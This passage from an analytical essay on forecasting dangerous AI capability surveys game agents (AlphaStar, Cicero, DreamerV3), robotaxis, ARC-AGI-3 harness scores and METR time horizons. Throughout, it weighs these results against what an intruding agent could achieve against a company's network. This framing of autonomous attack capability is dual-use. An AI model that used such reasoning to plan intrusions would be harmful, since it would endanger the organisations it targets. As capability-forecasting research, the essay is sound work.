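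StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, so an agent that plays only its latest self may cycle through them without improving. AlphaStar's designers therefore built a league of agents. The main agents trained against themselves and past versions of every agent in the league, with more games against the opponents that beat them most. Other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses, some for flaws in the current main agents and others for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. After 44 days the league contained almost 900 players, and the main agents had to handle all of them, including those with strategies that would be rare in ordinary play.

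AlphaStar depended heavily on human players. Before the league began, it learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games, which alone put it above 84 percent of players. In a smaller experiment on one map, an agent trained with full use of human data reached a rating of 1,540, while one trained without any reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" opponent. AlphaStar also played without full observability but trained with some of it. During training, part of the system could see the opponent's side of the game to help judge how well AlphaStar was doing, and the designers removed this before the real matches.

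Vinyals and colleagues say they tested AlphaStar under "approximately stationary conditions". It played on anonymous accounts, which made it hard for opponents to study its habits. When the publisher changed the available maps a few weeks before the test, the designers had AlphaStar play only on the four maps that remained instead of retraining it.

### Negotiation and exploration

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. Promises aren't binding. Self-play works poorly here because an agent may learn conventions that human allies don't share. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* that a self-play program with superhuman results in the two-player version did badly in games with several humans, even without conversation.

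Their agent, Cicero, first predicts what each player would do from how people have acted after similar conversations. It then assumes that players also look after their own interests. For each player i, the planning algorithm looks for a policy πᵢ that maximizes

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the player's expected result, given what the others do (π₋ᵢ). The human-like policy is τᵢ, D measures how far πᵢ departs from it, and λ is the weight on D. With a large λ, Cicero predicts that people will act as they usually do after such a conversation, while with a small λ it predicts that they will do whatever gives them the highest expected result.

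Cicero then chooses its moves, and a language model writes messages that fit them. In one example, Cicero plays France and suggests a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that England will withdraw, and moves its fleet away. If England replies angrily, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90 percent and keeps its armies on the coast. It also turns down a deal that would leave it too exposed. Separate filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give away too much.

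Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy in 2022 with 82 people who didn't know they were playing a program. Its average score was 25.8 percent, against 12.4 percent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game. This is the strongest entry in the single-agent column, because Cicero had to win cooperation from people who might betray it. But its designers gave it records of 125,261 human games, and it considered only how a conversation would affect the current turn.

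DreamerV3 learned without being given the rules, human examples or a full view of its environment, though it worked alone. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, where they used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Like MuZero, it learns a model of its environment, and it improves by practicing inside that model. Its hardest task was to find a diamond in Minecraft, a game set in large, randomly generated worlds. The agent sees only what is in front of it and has to obtain 12 items in sequence within 36,000 steps, or half an hour of play.

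Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. An experienced person needs about 20 minutes to find one. The agents received rewards along the way, and the designers made blocks easier to break because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random struggles to hold a key down for long.

### Robotaxis

Taxi driving is the textbook's hard case, made easier only because the rules are mostly known. Parked vans hide pedestrians, lanes close without notice, and other road users have their own plans. Alphabet's Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, across Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo's city totals add up to 221 million miles by the end of March, so its cars drove about 50 million miles in the following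 three months. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September in California alone.

Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. A separate study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but that the rate per mile fell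 and most of the crashes were minor.

Robotaxis get help too. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A good map restores some observability because it shows what is around the corner, except for anything that moved there recently. It also limits how much can change without warning, which is why stationarity is rated only "partly". Even so, robotaxis are better evidence than any game, because they drive among real people and nobody can reset the situation after a mistake.

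### Narrow systems as false alarms

A forecaster who raised an alarm each time a program first dropped another assumption would have raised alarms in 1992 for handling other agents, in 2017 for hidden information, and in 2019 for long horizons and, in part, unknown rules. As warnings of general dangerous capability in those systems, all of these alarms would have been false. None of the programs could break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen, and AlphaStar couldn't play chess.

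The forecaster would also have been watching the wrong systems, because language models became the main source of concern. In 2022 researchers still tested language models mainly on fixed sets of written questions. In these tests, the model sees the whole question and answers once, while nothing changes and nobody else acts. On that evidence, language models had dropped none of the five assumptions, whereas AlphaStar had dropped three and part of a fourth.

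Narrow systems weren't entirely harmless, and their techniques spread. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reported in 2019 that Sandholm had founded companies that might use Pluribus's methods in services for business and military clients. Hafner and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for most of these games, had also become important for improving language models. A forecaster who allows several years between a signal and its outcome might count the 2019 alarms as early signs of what such training would later do for language models, although the alarms did not identify programs trained on text as the source of the danger.

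A stricter rule, requiring a single system to drop all five assumptions before a warning, would have avoided the false alarms about game-playing programs, because none of them dropped stationarity. This is only weak support for the stricter rule, because it would have produced no warning about any system through 2022, including the language models.

The programs' success also depended on almost unlimited practice, a condition outside the five. Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work in any contest between two teams that "can be simulated in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances". *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which describes a successor to DreamerV3, explains that such practice is often infeasible for physical robots. A half-trained robot may do damage, and somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt. An intruder also can't attack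 the same company a million times to learn how its defenders react, although it could practice on copies of common software. The game results would have looked much less alarming in a catalogue that included a column for practice.

The forecaster might instead count only general systems. A program that accepts only StarCraft observations and can give only StarCraft orders can't attack a network, however many assumptions it has dropped. Excluding such programs doesn't depend on hindsight, because people distinguished narrow from general AI long before language models became worrying.

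But "general" needs a precise definition, and the obvious one in 2018, a single learning method that works on many tasks, would have included the false alarms again. The AlphaZero paper has the word in its title, and Hafner and colleagues call DreamerV3 a general algorithm, but both need a separate training run for each task. A stricter definition would require a single trained model that can attempt many kinds of task without further training. This excludes AlphaZero and DreamerV3 and includes language models. It may also include Gato, a 2022 model that Hafner and colleagues describe as one large network trained on expert demonstrations of many tasks. Gato raised no comparable alarm about dangerous capability, so even the stricter definition doesn't separate the cases perfectly.

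There is therefore a sound reason to restrict the catalogue to general systems, but anyone who chooses the exact boundary today already knows which systems turned out to matter. The restriction also changes the claim, because generality would then explain why language models became worrying and AlphaStar did not, and dropped assumptions would have to explain some further difference among general systems. It would remove every row of the table, leaving only the few years in which language models have worked as agents. Their benchmark scores rose over the same years, so it is hard to tell whether the scores or the dropped assumptions gave the better warning.

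## Tests that withhold the rules and the goal

The main controlled test of the known-rules assumption for general AI models is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions. It scores a player's first attempt, whereas MuZero needed weeks or years of practice to learn the rules of Atari games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026. Leading AI models scored 0.26 percent that day, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By early September one model had reached 99.9 percent, though only in a harness that let it keep its earlier reasoning.

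### How the games work

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and takes one action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking a cell. The player has to find out what the keys do and how to win. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine its lessons with new ones. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so the player needs only basic ideas about objects, space, physics and things that pursue goals.

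The designers wanted knowledge of one game to help little with the next. They treated two games as too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs. They also required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with exceptions for tutorial levels. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are hidden and harder, and they rely on different mechanics. ARC Prize uses half of the hidden games to test commercial models and the other half for a competition.

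Ten members of the public tried each game, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept only games that at least two testers completed, which is the basis for its statement that humans score 100 percent. Some people can solve each game, but a typical person doesn't solve all of them. Francois Chollet, who designed the benchmark, wrote in a comment at the launch that two to eight of the ten testers finished each game, usually at least five. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48 percent.

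### Scoring by the number of actions

The score for a level is (h / a)², where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median for testers who finished the level. A model that takes fewer than h actions gets a small bonus. In the technical report's example, people need 10 actions and a model needs 100, so the model scores (10 / 100)² = 0.01, or 1 percent. With 20 actions, it would score 25 percent.

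Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. Suppose a model matches the human figure on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, which earns 0.25 on each, and never finishes level 4. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15 percent, although it completed three of the five levels.

Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error, which had worked well in an early competition on the benchmark in August 2025. The winner was a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and then tried as many of them as it could.

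However, the score can hide slow learners. ARC Prize stops a commercial model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so it would stop the model in the 100-action example after 50 actions and give it no credit. An attacker may not care whether an agent needs ten times as many attempts as a person if the attempts are cheap and go unnoticed.

Some evidence suggests that the low scores in spring were mostly real failures to understand the games. ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by two models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what an action did nearby but misunderstood how the whole game worked. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

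### From 0.26 to 100 percent

The table shows official scores from 2026. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while the provider adapter adds memory features that the model's maker designed for that model.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | 0.26% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
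| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The first row isn't quite comparable with the rest. At launch, Chollet described the human baseline as the second-best tester's result, but April's technical report uses the median, which is easier to match. That report gives 0.50 percent for the best launch model, Claude Opus 4.6. The difference from the first row is tiny compared with the later rise.

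In one run with the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote itself notes in a shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December scores and the competition results, which ARC Prize announced on December 4. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 percent, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Competition entries have to be open source and run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard by running a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected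 guesses and reusable scripts in files it can read later. So learning an unfamiliar game no longer requires one of the most expensive models, although Frieder's software was designed for this competition.

### What a harness lets the model keep

A leading model usually writes private reasoning before it replies. In July, OpenAI's researchers found that the standard harness deleted this reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could look back at no more than 42 grids, while a person can need 50 actions to complete a later level.

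OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's provider adapter gives GPT-6 Astra the same two features.

Neither feature reveals anything about a game's rules. But a model can't learn rules over many turns if it keeps losing its conclusions, so it is the model and harness together that no longer need the assumption. GPT-6 Astra's results with different amounts of private reasoning fit this explanation. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2 percent with private reasoning switched off and 17.5 percent with a little, probably because without private reasoning it did its thinking in its visible replies, which the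 harness kept. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. That criticism is right, but the title goes too far, because the better model and the better harness each made a large difference. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. Even with both memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent on the easier public games.

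Other harnesses add a method of working as well as memory. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model identify the objects in a game, write the rules as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent this way. Within a single month, the same model had scored 13.3, 38.3 and 95.35 percent on the same 25 games. Part of the last increase came about because Zeng and colleagues reran, with more reasoning, the games on which the model scored below 80, and kept the better result.

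Writing down a theory and testing it is useful in many settings, but Schema's designers knew the format of the games, and a harness can fit some games much better than others. Researchers at Duke University had earlier built a harness that lets a model search its own history with code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one public game and left it at 0 on another. These results look more like help with particular games than a general ability to learn rules.

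### The positions of ARC Prize and OpenAI

In the technical report, ARC Prize argues that its official scores should show how models handle problems nobody has prepared them for. If designers put enough of their own strategy into a harness, the score measures their intelligence as well as the model's. A shared minimal interface also makes models from different companies easier to compare, and ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to win using only that interface.

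OpenAI argues that no benchmark tests a model in isolation, because somebody always chooses the settings. It says its models are trained to use their earlier reasoning and its customers use them that way, so a test that removes the reasoning understates what they can do. OpenAI has a commercial interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize confirmed in its own September runs that these settings affect results.

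Chollet had already narrowed the dispute in his July reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejected harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, even if they differ between companies, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

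A forecaster of dangerous capability should generally use the adapter score, because an attacker can turn on the same features. The standard score is better for comparing how much different models can do with little help. In July, though, the official score of 7.8 percent was a poor guide to what someone could already do with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the games still guarantee

ARC-AGI-3 withholds the rules but leaves the other four assumptions mostly in place. The player sees the whole grid, although a game may track a few things that aren't on it. Most games take a person only minutes. The rules are deterministic and don't change during a game, except that later levels add new mechanics. There are no opponents with goals of their own, and the guards and patrols in some games follow fixed rules. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra coding tools, it wrote a small program that modeled the patrols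 in one such game.

Even the assumption that the agent knows the rules still partly holds. The launch prompt told the model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. After each action, the model also sees which level it is on, so it knows immediately when it has succeeded, unlike an intruder in a company's network. Many games also have an undo key, and nothing happens while the model thinks.

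The games may also become more familiar as a group. Keeping them hidden stops a developer from training a model on the answers, but not from training it on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used those puzzles' number code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention the code or the name of the test. A model trained on similar games would know what kinds of rules to expect, and its score would partly reflect that knowledge.

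ARC Prize itself says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and results from office work support this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a perfect score on the games. A careful catalogue entry would therefore record that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, with general memory features, stopped needing known rules in short, visible, deterministic, single-player games.

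### How much warning the scores gave

ARC-AGI-3 had been out for 162 days when GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on it on September 3. A forecaster who waited for near-perfect play before marking the assumption as dropped would have done so only that day, when the score had almost no room left to rise. The official score had climbed from 0.43 percent in May to 7.8 percent in July, which gave about two months' notice at most. In this case the gradually rising score was a better warning than a yes-or-no entry for whether the assumption still held, which depended on the same benchmark anyway.

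The harness experiments gave earlier signs. By April, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the Duke harness had solved all three public games its designers worked with, in about as many actions as people needed. A forecaster who recorded the best result from any harness could have had almost five months' notice that models would learn unfamiliar games, but would have had to judge how much of each result came from the harness's designers. The full set of games couldn't have given a warning before March 2026, because ARC Prize hadn't released it. ARC Prize plans to launch its next benchmark in early 2027, but Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can invent new ideas, so it may not show whether models can also learn hidden rules when the state is hidden, the rules change or an opponent interferes.

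## Tests with longer tasks

Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person only minutes, so they show little about whether agents can manage without a short horizon. The best-known evidence on that assumption comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the working time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. By November 2026 the figure had risen to about a working week.

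### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), describes 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. In a three-second task, the agent has to identify which of four file names is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, it has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. In an eight-hour task, it has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30.

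METR timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful attempt times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

Each model then runs in a harness and attempts every task about eight times. A program scores the results, and METR converts each score to a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance.

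Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's passes and fails. If a task takes people time t, the model's probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. The time horizon is h, because a task with t = h gives p = 1/2 whatever the value of β. β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable.

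For example, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR put the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.815. For a one-hour task, (60 / 137)^0.815 is 0.51, so GPT-5 should succeed 66 percent of the time (1 / 1.51). For an eight-hour task, the same calculation gives 26 percent.

A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for most work, but higher rates are hard to measure. In a January note for METR (2026) on the measure's limits, Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length. Far fewer than 1 percent of those tasks could be faulty, or a perfect model would appear to fail.

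### From seven months to 3.6

METR plots the logarithms of leading models' time horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. In early 2026, METR released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The table compares the two sets of tasks.

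| | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The recent trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35 and 57 percent, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The choice of tasks therefore affects the doubling time as well as the horizons.

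Models soon outgrew version 1.1 too. In May 2026, METR warned on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a newer set of tasks, some much longer than before. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information, reports that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

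At that rate, going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour working month would take log₂(167 / 40) ≈ 2.06 doublings, or 7.4 months. A month-long horizon would then arrive in early July 2027, counting from the update. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated the older trend to a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The new rate isn't clearly an acceleration, though. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, and the doubling time in version 1.1 was already 89 days for models released since 2024. The seven-month figure was an average over a period that included several slower years.

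### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also included tasks that no program can score. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation that METR might use in its own research, and METR's researchers rate the design. In another, the model scores philosophical arguments. An agent that writes software can run it and see an error message within seconds, but running an evaluation doesn't show whether its design is good, because it may run perfectly and still measure nothing of interest.

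Press accounts of the results differ. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal quotes a more favorable rating from METR, which placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task and every model a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both reports could be right if a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using. Models did worse than people on the philosophical arguments.

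These tasks remove the clear signal of success, the half of the known-rules assumption that ARC-AGI-3 keeps. A model designing an evaluation understands its tools but has to judge for itself whether the result is good. The evidence so far suggests that agents find it harder to work without this signal than without knowing how their environment works.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate test, supports the same conclusion. Models chose the better of two proposals for AI safety research in 92 pairs. Experienced researchers had rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test includes only pairs on which they had strong opinions. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Another human researcher would agree with them an estimated 77 percent of the time, so even experts have no exact standard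 for judging proposals.

METR has few judgment tasks, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them. It also uses other evidence when it assesses a particular model. Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research relied mainly on information from the developer, Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). METR also ran a few tests of its own, including a benchmark of conceptual argument and a task in which the model carried out open-ended research and wrote a report.

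### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

The longest tasks matter most for the newest models, and METR has the least human data on them. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions. Faisal reports that the human times in the November update are mostly estimates too. The resulting uncertainty is visible in METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, which was about 12 hours with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

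With so little data, a handful of tasks can change the result. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon using only the tasks METR had kept private. The horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because this left out a few public machine learning problems on which the model had done very well. Its success rate on one of them was 100 percent, up from zero for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

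*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) had already criticized a similar weakness. It pointed out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which that year's leading models were improving, and that developers could train for these tasks because the topics were public. One reply was that the case for exponential growth depends on six years of models and on similar trends in other data, so errors in a few tasks would not overturn it.

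The human times are noisy as well. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Such errors probably exaggerate the horizons of the best models, since the longest recorded times are often too high. Barry's rough correction reduces these horizons by about 30 percent, but anything from 0 to 60 percent is plausible.

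*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 29, found an error in the opposite direction. METR leaves out failed human attempts because, Kwa explains, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The reanalysis found that accounting for these failures raises time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Including the uncertainty in human times also widens the confidence intervals by 14 percent. If all the human times were off by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

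The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of this reanalysis, which matters more to a forecaster than errors in the horizons themselves. At 3.6 months per doubling, even if every horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, the date of a month-long horizon would shift by only about four months. The trend itself could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the recorded lengths of those tasks would then be too short compared with those of the easy ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

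The length METR assigns to a task also depends on whose time it measures. Kwa and colleagues tried a few real tasks from METR's own software and found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If that ratio held for longer tasks, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours would take somebody who already knew the project about two to eight hours.

### Differences between kinds of task

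METR's headline figure applies mainly to software. In his January note, Kwa reports that models have similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when they operate a computer by looking at the screen. Poor perception is one cause. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

METR's reply to this objection is that horizons have also grown exponentially in other domains, from different starting points. But a critic quoted in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that the other tests share METR's faults, because many of their human completion times are also guesses, their tasks are also artificial, and AI companies train models to do well on them. If so, the agreement between domains is weaker evidence than it looks. In any case, an attacker who needs an agent to click through unfamiliar programs can't assume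 that it will manage tasks as long as the coding tasks it can complete.

Task length may not measure difficulty consistently, even within METR's own tests. METR assumes in fitting its curve that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

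Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. They don't challenge the exponential trend, and they found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time outside the flat stretch. But the available tasks end at about 30 hours, and there may be more flat or steep stretches beyond that. For this reason alone, the estimate of 7.4 months to go from week-long to month-long tasks could be much too long or much too short.

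Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a general ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published time horizons, and closer to them than the horizons from their own curve were. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks rather than task length. This possibility weakens the case for treating the chart as separate evidence in a catalogue, because a time horizon would then behave much like a capability index expressed in hours.

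### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured in human time. This is the compounding of errors described earlier, with minutes in place of steps. The probability of success is then

p = 2^(−t / h),

which halves each time the task gets longer by h. For p = 0.8, t is h × log₂(1.25), or 0.32 × h, so the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon.

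METR measured a wider gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons than Ord's model predicts. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, and GPT-5's was 5.5 times shorter. Given GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, Ord's model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. The model also predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on 9 percent of eight-hour tasks, while METR's curve gives 26 percent. Real agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than they would with a constant failure rate.

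The likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a model. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have passed six out of six attempts on only one task in 64. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In 83 percent of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if attempts were independent. Ord's constant rate might still apply within a single task, but the rate would differ from task to task.

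This affects estimates of what an attacker could do by trying again. If each attempt independently had a 50 percent chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97 percent of the time. But if a third of the tasks are beyond the model, repeated attempts can't raise its success rate much above two-thirds.

The measured ratio is uncertain. Barry's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make METR's fitted curve shallower, which widens the gap between the two horizons. When Barry replaced the results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones, the horizons became nine hours and a little over two hours, a ratio of about four. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues instead that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long,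 because difficult tasks lower the true figure more than easy ones raise it. Ord's one-third is a reasonable first guess, but it is too uncertain to rely on for forecasting when agents will become reliable.

### Long tasks in an easy environment

METR's time horizon measures performance on tasks where the other four assumptions mostly hold. Its designers make the tasks self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can check. The agent can usually inspect the relevant files, and they don't change unless it changes them. In the original set, only five tasks involved writing code that had to withstand an adversary. Kwa notes that none involved ongoing interaction with a person, so a three-year time horizon wouldn't show whether an agent could replace an employee who works with colleagues. Kwa and colleagues also found that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length.

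METR's tests only partly measure whether agents can work over a long horizon. Agents usually finish much faster than people, often because they write in one go what a person would build up gradually. A task that takes a person eight hours may therefore require far fewer decisions from an agent. However, METR excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can count as a long task when each repair exposes a new fault.

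Success on such tasks does require an agent to recover from its mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them it had kept repeating an action that didn't work. In 32 failed attempts on harder tasks, the later model o1 did this only twice, though it gave up too early in 16. A longer time horizon is good evidence that agents have become better at keeping a project going when errors are visible and they can easily try again.

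Results from ordinary work suggest that performance depends heavily on those conditions. Faisal reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on the checkable tasks in METR's original set. He also cites Ramez Naam, an author and investor, who used company data to estimate that the 80 percent horizon on real work was nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough, because employees choose which tasks to hand over and may judge success differently than METR does, but it fits Hong's results on office work.

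A week-long time horizon is therefore a real but limited warning about intrusions that take a week. It indicates that an agent can complete a technical project of that size about half the time when the target doesn't change. It provides little evidence about what the agent would do if an administrator changed the passwords on the third day.

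## Tests with hidden information, changing conditions or other agents

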